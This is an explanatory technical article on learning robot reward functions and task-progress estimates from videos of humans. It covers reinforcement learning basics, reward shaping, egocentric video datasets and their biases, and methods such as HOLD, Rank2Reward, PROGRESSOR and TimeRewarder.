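# Learning reward functions and task-progress estimates from videos of humans

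## What a video of a person can tell a learner about a task

Learning reward functions from video is a branch of robot learning in which researchers train a model on recordings of people doing ordinary jobs, such as cooking or tidying. The model gives each moment of a job a number that represents how far along the job is, how far the scene is from the desired result, or whether the job is complete. A robot can then practise the same job with that number as its feedback. The main appeal of videos of people is that they are extremely plentiful and already cover many household chores. Robot data is harder to get. In *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which robots with few skills cannot gather much useful data, and without that data they gain few skills.

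In a six-second clip of a person opening a microwave, a hand grasps the handle and pulls, the door swings out, the light inside comes on, and the hand withdraws. The clip shows how the scene changes, the order of the changes, and the final state, with the door open. If the person wears the camera, which makes the footage egocentric, the clip also shows the hand and the handle at close range. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such footage reveals the order of actions, the changes in objects and the progression of the task, among other things.

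The clip is passive video, meaning footage with no record of the actions taken and no reward labels. McCarthy and colleagues add that raw video has no label for the goal and no mark where an attempt ends, and that it omits touch, force and the body's sense of its own position. A stiff latch may need a firm tug, but the pictures do not show how hard the person pulled. An engineer cannot fill in the missing robot commands afterwards, because the movements of a human arm do not correspond to the motor commands of any particular robot. Unlabelled pictures alone also do not separate the changes a person caused from those that merely happened. The hand moved the door and the door switched on the light, but a shadow that crossed the counter at the same moment was unrelated. The clip does not show why the person wanted the door open either, and recorded behaviour can only partly answer such questions.

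### Reward, value and policy

In reinforcement learning, a learner works out by trial and error how to collect reward. In the standard account, given in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a new state and a single number, the reward. The policy is how the learner chooses an action in each state, and the reward function is the rule that produces the number. For the microwave, the simplest reward function gives 1 at the step when the door is first fully open and 0 at every other step.

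The learner tries to make the total reward over time as large as possible, and usually later rewards count for less. The total, called the return, is then

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward and the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and the simple microwave reward, a robot that opens the door on its third step from now has a return of 0.9², or 0.81. A robot that needs ten steps has a return of 0.9⁹, about 0.39. The value function gives the return a learner can expect from a state, given its policy. It therefore rises as the opening of the door comes nearer, even while the reward itself stays at 0, and this is why a good deal of the work on video tries to learn values. A value belongs to a policy as well as to a scene, though. A gripper resting on the handle is worth a lot under a policy that pulls cleanly and little under one that tends to slip.

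Rewarding a robot only when it finishes a task slows learning. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that a final success signal doesn't show whether a particular action moved the task forward, changed nothing or undid earlier work. A robot that has never opened a microwave gets zero reward on every attempt, whether it almost succeeded or missed the handle. The obvious remedy is to reward intermediate steps as well.

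Sutton and Barto are wary of that remedy. In their chapter on Markov decision processes, the formal model behind reinforcement learning, they say that a reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. In chess, for example, a program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them and still lose the game. The same problem arises for most rewards learned from video, since they score the steps along the way.

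### Copying the movement or extracting its purpose

An engineer can track the hand in the microwave clip and make the robot's gripper follow the same path. This may work if the robot has a similar reach and the microwave stands in the same place, but it fails if the handle is on the other side or the gripper cannot turn the way a wrist does. Alternatively, the engineer can work out the goal of the movement and let the robot find its own way to achieve it.

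The second approach comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for a policy. They prefer the reward because they consider it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Two of the three algorithms in the 2000 paper require the demonstrator's entire policy, which a passive video does not supply, so work on video has to recover the reward by other means. The definition also assumes optimal behaviour, which an ordinary person filmed in a kitchen is unlikely to show.

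Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, applied the idea to a real robot. They recorded about a dozen phone videos of each of two tasks, opening a door and pouring a liquid. They ran the frames through a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, cut each video into steps within which the network's features varied little, and trained a simple classifier for each step. The reward was a weighted sum of the classifiers' outputs, with each step worth up to twice the one before. This method is a drastic simplification of inverse reinforcement learning. It treats every visual feature and every moment as independent of the others, so a handful of videos is enough to fit the model.

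The robot trials tested door opening. A robot arm started from a demonstration, given by a person guiding the arm, that succeeded about one time in ten. It then practised for 11 rounds of ten attempts, with a reward computed from camera images. By the end it opened the door every time, and it learned about as fast as, or faster than, a comparison run whose reward came from a motion sensor on the door handle. This held even when the reward came from videos of human hands. The robot could therefore learn the goal from videos of people and the movement from its own practice, as the field hopes robots will. However, the guided start contributed a good deal to the result, and the camera viewpoint was fixed. The team also built a reward for pouring but checked it only on video. In one test clip it stayed flat while liquid ran into a glass, and the team suspected that the liquid looked too much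 like the glass.

### Four kinds of output

A designer who wants a learner to infer the purpose of a task still has to decide what the learner's output should mean. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods by the question each one's output answers, because a single number may stand for visual similarity, progress, a preference or an expected return. Four kinds of output cover most of the work on human video. The table gives each one for the frame three seconds into the microwave clip, when the hand is on the handle and the door is just starting to move.

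| Output | For this frame | When a designer wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Place in time: a progress estimate from 0 (begun) to 1 (done) | 0.5 | For frequent feedback during practice, when the only data are unlabelled recordings of successes |
| Distance to a goal, often in time steps | 3 seconds to go | For choosing between possible next moves, when a picture of the desired end is available |
| Success or failure | Not done | For deciding when to stop, or which attempts to keep |
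| Stage reached | Pulling, after reaching and grasping | For long tasks in which similar scenes recur |

On a smooth recording, the four measures roughly agree. They can differ if the door slips from the person's fingers at the fourth second and swings shut, and the person has to open it again. A place-in-time score learned only from smooth recordings may keep rising. The distance to the goal should jump back up, and the stage should return to reaching. A success classifier outputs "not done" throughout, so it does not reflect the setback. The opposite problem arises when the person lets go of the handle to get a better grip. Liang and colleagues observe that a score based on visual distance can count this retreat as lost progress, while a score trained on time can credit it whether or not it helped.

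Stages matter most when a single frame doesn't show how far the task has progressed. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to pick up and place several objects. The first and second picks look nearly identical but occur at different points in the task. A video of a person putting two cups into a microwave, one after the other, has the same ambiguity.

Some models only judge which of two moments or two attempts is better. Comparisons are often easier to obtain than scores, according to Zhang and colleagues, but a designer usually has to convert them into a score before a robot can train on them.

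### Adding a score without changing the best behaviour

The chess problem has at least a partial known remedy. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a bicycle simulation that Randløv and Alstrøm described in 1998. The learner earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away from it. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around the starting point, collecting reward on each approach.

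Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without this effect. Give every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and on each move from s to a next state s′ add the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

that is, gamma times the next score minus the present score. This is potential-based shaping. Let the microwave task pass through four scenes with scores 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and set γ = 1. The three steps then earn 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.0. If the robot lets the door fall back from the 0.7 scene to the 0.4 scene it loses 0.3, and when it pulls the door out again it regains 0.3. Moving back and forth earns nothing, however often the robot does it.

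The proof rests on the same cancellation. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the two terms in s₁ cancel. Over a whole attempt, all the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the negative of the starting score and a final term that either shrinks toward zero with discounting or is the same for every attempt that ends in the same final state. The expected return of every action available in a state s therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the argument also covers near-optimal policies. For γ = 1, the slides also set the score of the final state to 0. Subtracting 1 from all four microwave scores meets that condition and leaves the step rewards unchanged.

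Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant or adding a constant to it, may alter the best behaviour unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) later extended the result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

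The ideal potential is the optimal value function of the original task. With it, a learner could act perfectly by looking one step ahead. Nobody has this function in advance, so in practice it has to be approximated. The 1999 paper built potentials from distances to a goal and from the number of subgoals reached. A progress estimate learned from human video can be understood as another such approximation, based on watching people instead of on knowledge of the problem's structure.

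The guarantee only protects the best behaviour under some other reward, such as the 1 for a fully open door. If the progress estimate is the robot's only reward, there is nothing to protect. With γ = 1, the total reward for an attempt is then the last score minus the first, so training favours whatever final scene the model scores highest, even if that score is wrong. The guarantee also requires the same scene to get the same score each time. If the model's score rises as the seconds pass, the robot will be rewarded for moving the door back and forth. The guarantee does not cover the simpler practice of giving the raw score as a reward at every step, under which a robot that holds the door at 0.7 can receive more reward than one that finishes.

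### From a dozen clips to a million

In 2016 each task needed its own reward, learned from a few videos of that task. Zhang and colleagues trace how researchers later learned nearness to a goal from the order of frames and from goal images, then used similarity scores from large models trained on images and text, and had language models write reward functions as code. LIV (2023) used videos without action records to learn values for goals given as images or words. *Dream2Reward* (2026) places it among the early general-purpose rewards, followed in 2025 and 2026 by larger models that train directly on robot data: ReWiND, VLAC, RoboReward, Robo-Dopamine and Robometer. To build Robometer, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) took a vision-language model, a large model trained on images or video together with text, and trained it on more than a million recordings, many of them of failed attempts.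 It outputs a progress estimate, a success verdict and a preference between two attempts. Across several ways of using it to train robots, success rates were 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best competing method. The recordings show people and 21 kinds of robot, and the human videos include Epic-Kitchens, a set of first-person cooking videos that the team added for its varied scenes. Because Robometer was trained on human and robot recordings together, these gains do not measure what human video contributes by itself.

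## Choosing the footage and finding out what it leaves out

People filmed Epic-Kitchens, one of the sources for Robometer, in their own kitchens, so cupboards, lighting and habits vary between clips, but the footage includes no workshops or building sites. Every reward learned from video has a similar limit, because the model learns what a finished task looks like from the people and places on film, and its scores for other people and places are extrapolations.

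### The main collections

The usual source of everyday footage is *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021). Fourteen research teams gave head-mounted cameras to 931 people in nine countries, who wore them for one to ten hours at a time. Annotators then wrote a timestamped sentence for each thing the wearer did, about 13 sentences per minute of video. EPIC-KITCHENS-100 is far smaller and covers only unscripted kitchen activity.

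Two other well-known collections are different. Something-Something V2 consists of short clips in which crowd workers act out a given phrase, such as putting one thing on another. HowTo100M consists of narrated how-to videos from the web, mostly filmed from a bystander's viewpoint.

Since 2025, companies have released much larger amounts of first-person video of people at work. Build AI's *Egocentric-10K* comes entirely from factories, and its *Egocentric-100K* covers manual labour in general. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) shows trades such as bricklaying, sewing and engine repair, and *RoboCap-10k* (Hughes, Ali and colleagues, 2026) records workers during paid shifts. *EgoDex* and *EgoVerse* are smaller but were built for robot learning. *EgoDex* was filmed with Apple's Vision Pro headset, and *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) combines video from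 university labs and companies.

| First-person collection | Hours | People and places | Activities | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 931 people; 74 locations in 9 countries | Daily life at home, work and leisure | Timed written narrations |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 100 | 37 people; 45 kitchens in 4 cities | Unscripted kitchen activity | Narrations |
| EgoDex | 829 | Not reported | 194 tabletop tasks | 3D hand and upper-body positions |
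| EgoVerse | 1,362 | 2,087 people; 240 scenes | 1,965 tasks, in labs and outside | Hand and camera positions, task descriptions |
| Egocentric-10K | 10,000 | About 2,100 people; 85 factories | Factory work | Factory and worker numbers |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | About 14,200 people | Manual labour | Factory and worker numbers |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | 12,227 people; 15,548 workplaces and homes | 56 types of task, mostly skilled work | Machine-written descriptions, motion-sensor readings |
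| RoboCap-10k | 10,000 | 11 countries | 2,000 work tasks | Head and hand positions, task descriptions |

The EPIC-KITCHENS and EgoDex figures come from the comparison by Amirian and colleagues. Build AI doesn't state how many people it filmed, so the two head counts are its total hours divided by its mean hours per worker.

The length of a video dataset is a poor guide to what a reward model can learn from it. Egocentric-100K is a thousand times as long as EPIC-KITCHENS-100, but its clips are labeled only by factory and worker. An engineer who wants to teach a robot to open microwaves would first have to find out whether anyone in the footage opens one. Timed descriptions of actions matter more for rewards than for most other uses, because the start and end of an action determine where progress is 0 and where it is 1. Jawaid and Xiang (2025) note in *OpenEgo* that existing datasets often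 lack either detailed, timed descriptions of actions or annotations of the hands.

### Whose homes, and which tasks

The Ego4D teams found participants through word of mouth, advertisements and community notice boards, and some specifically recruited bakers, carpenters and mechanics. Demographic details exist for 64% of the camera wearers. The team reports that 45% are female and 96 people are over 50, a more varied group than the graduate students who filmed most earlier collections. Grauman and colleagues acknowledge that the wearers live mostly in cities and college towns, and that 74 locations are far from covering the globe. Because of the pandemic, the footage has a lot of cooking, cleaning and crafts and few public events. Short battery life also skewed it towards the busier parts of a person's day.

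A reward model learned from videos of people in their homes is more reliable in some homes than in others. Its score for "open the cupboard" is based on the cupboards in the videos, so a robot that correctly opens a cupboard with different fittings may get a low score.

Footage is also unevenly distributed across tasks. Fourteen scenarios account for 70% of Ego4D. A small commercial set, Humaid Tech's *EgoViz-120* (2026), is an extreme case. Floor mopping fills 47% of its hours, and all its footage comes from one region. Its publisher states both facts and advises users to account for them when sampling.

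Amirian and colleagues measure this unevenness with an effective number of categories,

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of hours in category i. If every category has the same share, N equals the number of categories, and it falls as a few of them take over. The 56 task types in HubEgo-100K have an effective number of 31, even after the team evened out the hours. The 35 kinds of hand action have an effective number of 20.8, and six of them fill just over half the hours. Rare content keeps turning up late: with the recordings in random order, the last tenth of the hours still adds about 84 new nouns to the descriptions. The team also warns that its evened-out mix doesn't match how often people do these tasks in the world.

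Privacy rules remove some tasks from the footage entirely. HubEgo-100K deleted all care tasks performed on another person, as well as segments showing children or other people's faces. These deletions are justified, but they mean that a reward for helping someone eat would have to come from another source.

### Ninety-five hinged doors and five sliding ones

Suppose an engineer gathers 100 clips of equal length labelled "open", of which 95 show hinged doors and five show sliding doors. The engineer trains a model to estimate progress by minimising the average squared error. The model is perfect on hinged doors but gives every frame of a sliding door a score of 0.5.

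If true progress runs evenly from 0 to 1, the squared error on the sliding doors averages 1/12, or about 0.083. Those frames are 5% of the data, so the average error over all 100 clips is only 0.05 × 0.083, or about 0.004. But a robot rewarded for changes in this score earns nothing for sliding a door open, however well it does it. A routine test could easily miss the problem, because if the engineer sets aside ten clips at random, there is a 58% chance that none of them shows a sliding door.

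A real model might do better or worse than this, depending on which visual cue it has learned. On a hinged door, the gap widens as the door swings outwards, so a model can fit the 95 hinged clips equally well by tracking either the gap or the swing. If it tracks the gap, it may work on sliding doors, but if it tracks the swing, it will probably score a sliding door as closed throughout. Only the five sliding clips can separate the two cues, and a large network may fit those five by memorising the particular doors.

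Counting each sliding-door clip 19 times gives the two door types equal weight. The faulty model's error then rises tenfold, to 0.042, which is much harder to overlook. But the engineer still has only five sliding-door clips, and they may all show the same door if they come from one house.

### Acted tasks and uploaded videos

Scripted recordings have clear labels and clean views, but the script can distort the goal. In the lab part of EgoVerse, people perform six set tasks on a workspace of roughly 40 by 60 centimetres. In one task, they repeatedly put an object into a container and tip it out for 40 seconds. A model that took the last frame as the goal would learn that success means either an object in the container or an empty container, depending on when the time ran out. The clips need to be cut into single placements before they are used to train a reward function.

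Outside the lab, the companies that supplied EgoVerse told people to keep their hands visible and retained only segments with a lot of object handling. Spontaneous video is much messier. *Joint-Aligned Latent Action* (2026) reports that objects often hide the hands in Ego4D and that many clips show idle movement. People also interrupt one task to start another, which makes any label based on elapsed time unreliable.

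Uploaded videos are biased in a different way. Grauman and colleagues point out that a human photographer chooses what web video shows, which is both a benefit and a source of bias. They add that the narration in HowTo100M only sometimes concerns what is happening on screen. A phrase such as "now fold the corners" could therefore become the label for a shot of the presenter's face. Uploaders also have good reason to cut waiting and botched attempts. If a video cuts from raw dough to a baked loaf, it gives a model trained on the order of frames no examples of the states in between.

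### Only successes, and endings in the wrong place

People who film a task usually finish it. Verghese and Atkeson (2026) observe in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* that large collections of human video generally contain only successful demonstrations. In such footage of someone pulling a door, the hand and the door always move together. A model can get the right score by tracking either one, and the data contains no examples where relying on the hand would give the wrong score.

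Their robot trials show a problem this can cause. They collected clips of people opening microwaves from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS and trained a model to predict how points on the object should move. The robot received reward when the real motion matched the prediction. They compared this reward with VIP, an earlier model also trained on human video, which scores how close a scene is to a picture of the goal. In one failed attempt, the robot missed the handle but still pulled back. VIP gave it some reward, while the motion-based reward stayed at zero because the microwave had not moved.

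The robot started with a policy that opened the door 45% of the time. After 100 practice attempts, success averaged 76.7% with the motion-based reward and 23.3% with VIP, over three runs each. The VIP runs varied widely. In a cloth-folding task, one VIP run led the robot to skip the first corner and move its gripper to where it would be at the end of a completed fold.

This comparison was between two methods trained on footage without failures, so it doesn't show how much adding failures would have helped VIP. It does suggest that a designer can avoid some false rewards by scoring the object instead of the arm, although the motion-based model also had the advantage of training on one task at a time.

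Wrong start and end times cause errors that are harder to notice. The six-second microwave clip, for example, should end when the door is fully open, with its frames labeled evenly from 0 to 1. If the clip stops at four seconds, the half-open door gets a score of 1, and a robot trained on that score gets no more reward for opening the door further. If the clip runs to eight seconds, after the person has put a bowl inside, the fully open door gets 0.75, so a robot that only opens the door can never score 1.

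Verghese and Atkeson found that the listed times in large collections are not always accurate, and they cut the portions where the object was out of view. This removes some of the error but doesn't identify the moment of completion. Ego4D's narrations have a similar limit because each one records only the time at which the annotator paused to type, not when the action began and ended.

### Steps off camera, and steps that filters remove

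Cameras miss some steps of a task. Ego4D's teams used seven camera models, and a downward-pointing camera captured the hands well, while one at eye level missed actions close to the body. A reward model trained on the eye-level video may get frames of a jar closed and then open, but none of the lid being twisted.

Researchers then remove much more footage. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) reports that quality control cut a pool of about 20,000 hours to about 10,000. Its developers dropped videos with unstable camera tracking and videos in which another person's hands were prominent, so the cuts probably affected tasks that two people do together most. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept about 1,850 of 18,000 hours. Something-Something V2 supplied less than 19 of those hours, and Ego4D supplied 273.

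Most of these filters serve policy learning, which mainly needs hand movements. A reward function also has to cover changes that happen without hands. The HubEgo-100K pipeline cuts every long stretch in which no hands appear, so a hand is visible in an estimated 94.7% of the sampled frames. It would cut most footage of bread rising, water coming to the boil or a bowl turning in the microwave. Uncut video may work better for tasks like these. Reka's RekaDaily-10k collection so far has 7,834 hours of uncut video of daily life, with only basic integrity checks.

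### Experiments that changed the footage

In *Ego Guidance*, Long, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on robot data together with Ego4D clips, which they used only to teach the model to predict what a scene will look like next. They compared three versions of Ego4D. The raw video came to 3,976 hours by their count. A filter for steady camera motion left 1,893 hours, and a further filter for visible hands left 975. On simulated tasks under unfamiliar conditions, the raw clips gave worse results than robot data alone. The steady clips helped slightly at most, and the clips with visible hands, about a quarter of the raw footage, did best. The differences were only one or two percentage points, according to Amirian and colleagues.

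Yuan and colleagues trained models on clips that each held one complete action, and separately on unsplit recordings with detailed descriptions. Training on the clips led to more accurate predictions of robot wrist movement with both types of model and both sets of robot data they tested. Errors were 2.8 to 5.7 times as high after training on EgoDex alone as after training on a similar amount of video from mixed sources, though the team attributes part of the gap to a difference in robot data.

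The evidence is mixed on whether more varied video helps. Punamiya and colleagues kept the amount of clothes-folding video fixed and varied who filmed it and where. Predictions for a new person improved when the training video included more people, and predictions for a new scene improved when it included more scenes. Beyond a moderate amount of video, more footage of the same scenes helped little. Amirian and colleagues cite a similar result from Lin and colleagues (2025), who had people demonstrate tasks with hand-held grippers. The score for pouring water rose from 0.14 with one training environment to 0.74 with sixteen. But when Long and colleagues held their video at 200,000 clips and increased the variety of scenes, objects or interactions, they saw no steady gain, and the greatest variety of objects gave worse results.

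These results may be compatible. Moving from one room to sixteen is a large change, whereas Long and colleagues drew their clips from a collection that already covered 8,000 tasks. The measures also differ. The EgoVerse tests scored predictions of human movement without running a robot, and Punamiya and colleagues say robot trials are still needed.

None of these experiments involved training a reward function. Complete clips and varied places probably help reward learning too, but the case for visible hands is weaker, as the boiling water example shows. A direct test would be to train the same progress model on two sets of footage of equal length, one with sliding doors and one without, and compare the scores and how well robots learn from them. Amirian and colleagues report that no controlled study of pretraining on first-person video has varied the number of people filming while keeping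 the total hours fixed.

### Checking a dataset before training

An engineer can catch many of these problems with a few days of work before training. Here is how the check could work for a door-opening reward.

1. List the doors, rooms and camera positions the robot will meet. For each type of door, count the separate people and places in the footage as well as the hours. Types with only a handful of places need new filming.

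2. Watch 100 clips chosen at random, from a little before the listed start to a little after the listed end. Note whether the attempt succeeds, whether the door stays in view and how far the listed times are from the real ones. If all 100 attempts succeed, failures probably make up less than 3% of the whole set.

3. Write down what counts as the start and the end, for example from the hand's first move towards the handle until the door is at rest and fully open. Trim every clip to that definition, and split recordings in which the person repeats the task. Keep stretches without hands if the object is still changing.

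4. Balance the types of door. Equal weights can make a model memorise a few rare clips, so a milder correction may be safer. Yuan and colleagues sampled their sources in proportion to the square root of each one's duration. Applied to the 95 hinged and five sliding doors, that rule would raise the sliding share from 5% to about 19%.

5. Reserve entire households for testing, so that no kitchen appears in both training and test clips. Report the error separately for each type of door, because the overall average hides the rare ones.

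6. Add failures: a hand that misses the handle, a door that stops halfway, a door that swings shut again. Film them in the same kitchens and with the same people as the successes, or the model may learn to recognise a failure by its wallpaper. Keep some of these pairs out of training, and check that the model gives each success a higher final score than the failure from the same kitchen before a robot practises on it.

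## Scoring frames by their place in time

Once an engineer has fixed where an action starts and ends, the easiest way to label each frame in between is by its position in the clip. If the person succeeds and wastes no time, every later frame is nearer to completion than every earlier one. A frame's timestamp can then serve as its progress label, so nobody has to annotate the frames. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) states the assumption that demonstrations are optimal and that optimal behaviour makes steady progress towards the goal.

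Reinforcement learning theory gives this some support. Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the goal, with no discounting. The return from any state is then minus the number of steps left. If a person takes the shortest route, minus the time remaining in the video equals the optimal value function, which is the ideal potential for shaping. The equality fails when the person hesitates, as people often do in kitchens.

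### A four-second pause

In a 10-second clip, a person opening a microwave stops from second 4 to second 8 to answer a question. Evenly spaced labels rise from 0.4 to 0.8 during the pause, although the frames are identical and the door does not move. The person has done four of the clip's six seconds of work, so the share of work done stays at 4/6, or 0.67, throughout the pause.

The pause also distorts the labels of frames before it. At second 2, the person has four seconds of work left, but the frame is labeled as eight seconds from the end. In a second clip with no pause, the frame at second 1 is labeled as five seconds from the end, so it looks closer to completion even though it comes from earlier in the task. Averaging over many clips helps if the pauses fall in different places, but people probably tend to stop at the same points, such as just before a difficult step.

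How much harm this does depends on what a model learns from the timestamps.

### Predicting the time between two frames

In *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022) trained a family of models called HOLD (Human Offline Learned Distances), which take the current image and a goal image and output a distance between them. They trained the models on Something-Something V2, a dataset of 220,847 clips of people handling objects, about four seconds long on average. They used no robot footage and ignored the action labels when training the distances.

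One version, HOLD-R, predicts the number of time steps directly. It minimises

Σ (d(sₜ, sₜ₊δ) − δ)²

over all clips, all starting frames t and all gaps δ. Any later frame can act as the goal, so a clip of 45 frames yields 990 training pairs. The predictions are rough. On clips kept out of training they were off by about 1.5 seconds on average, which is a lot for clips of four seconds.

In the microwave clip, pairs of identical pictures from the pause carry labels between zero and four seconds. The least-squares answer is their average, 1.3 seconds, so the model learns that a scene is more than a second away from itself. Alakuijala and colleagues ran into the same error at the ends of clips, where people idle after finishing. They corrected for it in the reward,

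r = −max(0, d(s′, g) − d(g, g)) / T

where s′ is the next picture, g is the goal picture and T is a scaling constant. Subtracting d(g, g) makes the reward zero on arrival, and no other scene can score higher. A robot therefore gains nothing by lingering partway, even though it receives a score at every step. The team also tried rewarding only the change in distance, and robots learned more slowly with it, possibly because the differences between neighbouring predictions are noisy.

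### Time-contrastive learning

The other version, HOLD-C, avoids predicting seconds. It uses time-contrastive learning, which maps each picture to a list of numbers, f(s), and arranges these so that frames close together in time end up close together. For a frame s, a neighbour s⁺ and a more distant frame s⁻, training aims for

‖f(s) − f(s⁺)‖² + m < ‖f(s) − f(s⁻)‖²

where m is a required margin. HOLD-C counted frames within 0.2 seconds as neighbours and frames more than 0.4 seconds away as distant. The distance to the goal is then the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers.

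A pause makes this condition impossible to meet, because its frames all look the same and both distances are zero. In real footage something always changes a little, such as a shadow or the person's head, and the training objective pushes the network to pick up these irrelevant changes. Distances of this kind are also the same in both directions, but knocking a cup over takes less time than standing it up again. Only HOLD-R can represent this difference.

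Even so, HOLD-C did better on the main simulated task, pushing a puck to a target. Robots that received its distances plus a reward for success took 80,000 steps to reach a level that took robots with the success reward alone 800,000. For opening a drawer, robots using HOLD-C took 150,000 steps, and those with the success reward alone had not caught up after 2.75 million. The gains were small on three easier tasks because the success reward alone already worked well. One of these was turning a tap in a way that no clip in the training footage shows.

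These speed-ups depended on extra help. Without the success reward, the robot in the pushing task learned to put its arm where the goal picture showed it and ignored the puck. The drawer task had a similar problem, and the team had to supply a second goal picture showing the gripper at the handle. In videos of successful attempts, a model can place a frame in time well enough from the hand alone.

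### Ranking two frames

Rank2Reward uses only the order of frames. A network gives each picture a score u(s), and the probability that frame i comes after frame j is

P(i after j) = exp u(sᵢ) / (exp u(sᵢ) + exp u(sⱼ))

Training minimises −log P of the true order over pairs of frames from the same video. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from game results. If the starting frame's score is set to 0, the probability that a frame s shows progress beyond the start is p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(s))), and Rank2Reward builds its reward on this probability.

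Ranking handles the pause better than regression. Two identical pictures get the same score, so P is one half whichever comes first, and the pair adds a fixed loss that doesn't depend on how the scene is scored. Pairs with one frame inside the pause and one outside it are still in the right order. However, the scores no longer measure how much work separates two scenes.

A ranking learned only from successes says nothing reliable about scenes that never occur in them, and a robot beginning to practise produces such scenes constantly. Yang and colleagues therefore also train a classifier, D, to tell frames of the demonstrations from frames of the robot's own attempts, and they multiply:

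r = p(s) × (D / (1 − D))^α

With α = 1, a scene with an estimated 90% chance of showing progress gets a reward of 0.9 if the classifier cannot distinguish it from a demonstration (D = 0.5). If D is 0.1, the reward drops to 0.1. The classifier limits false rewards, but it can also penalise a valid solution that nobody demonstrated.

### Predicting a range of progress

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR*, made uncertainty part of the prediction. Their model takes three pictures, an initial one i, a current one j and a goal g, and the label is the fraction of the way from i to g at which j occurs:

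δ = (j − i) / (g − i)

The model outputs a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a narrow normal distribution centred on δ to the predicted one. This divergence measures how badly one distribution approximates another. The reward is μ − 0.4H, where H is the entropy of the predicted distribution, which grows with σ. Doubling σ lowers the reward by 0.28, as much as losing more than a quarter of the task's progress would.

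For the paused pictures, with i and g at the two ends of the clip, the loss is smallest at a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of at least 0.115. The model's output can therefore reflect the ambiguous timing of this scene. The reward then dips at the scene, even for a robot that passes through it on the correct route.

PROGRESSOR lowers its progress estimates for unfamiliar scenes with a technique called push-back. While the robot practises, the model continues to train on the demonstrations, but it also trains on the robot's attempts, with a target of 0.9 times its current estimate. If nothing counteracted this, ten repetitions would cut an estimate of 0.8 to about 0.28. Estimates for scenes that also occur in the demonstrations recover, because the ordinary loss raises them again. *ProgAgent* (2026) keeps PROGRESSOR's loss but pushes estimates for unfamiliar scenes towards a mean of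 zero with a large spread.

PROGRESSOR beat five earlier methods on most of six tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop jobs for a robot arm. For opening a drawer and hammering, it overtook them after a tenth of the training. Push-back helped most on hammering and opening a door. Performance on the simplest task, reaching for a point, fell as training went on. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the robot had become so good that push-back was penalising expert behaviour.

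The demonstrations in those simulations came from scripted robots. For a separate test on a real robot arm, the team trained PROGRESSOR on human video, using more than a million frames from seven EPIC-KITCHENS participants. They added negative examples in which the current frame came from a different video. The team then recorded 40 robot demonstrations for each of four tasks: opening a drawer, closing it, pushing a block and placing a cup in a box. Half of the demonstrations were failures, such as the gripper missing the handle by a few centimetres. The robot learned by imitation, with each recorded moment weighted by exp(0.1 × reward).

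PROGRESSOR gave the highest average success rate over 20 trials per task. The comparison included VIP and R3M, another image model, both trained on the same kitchen footage. GVL, which has a vision-language model put shuffled frames in order, did about as well as PROGRESSOR on placing the cup and closing the drawer but much worse on the other two tasks. The result is encouraging for human video because PROGRESSOR's model had never seen this robot, but it is less secure than it looks. With 20 trials, the standard error is 11 percentage points if the true success rate is 50%. The reward also has only a small effect on the weighting, since a whole unit of extra reward makes a moment count only about 11% more. According to the supplement to *PROGRESSOR* (2025), the real-robot test did not use push-back, so no experiment in the paper combines push-back with human video.

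### Playing the clip backwards

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, found a way to get examples of lost progress from recordings of successes. Their model looks at two frames, u and v, in either order, and predicts

d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

where T is the number of frames in the clip. The label runs from −1 to 1. A door swinging open gives positive labels, and the same frames in reverse show a door closing and give negative ones. Training divides the range into 20 bins, splits each label between the two nearest bins and minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ yₖ log pₖ, where yₖ is the label's share in bin k and pₖ the model's. During practice, the reward for a step is the predicted distance between two successive pictures.

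Reversal also solves much of the problem caused by the pause. Two identical frames appear with positive and negative labels of equal size, which average to zero, so a robot that stands still receives no reward. However, the distances between frames before and after the pause are still too long.

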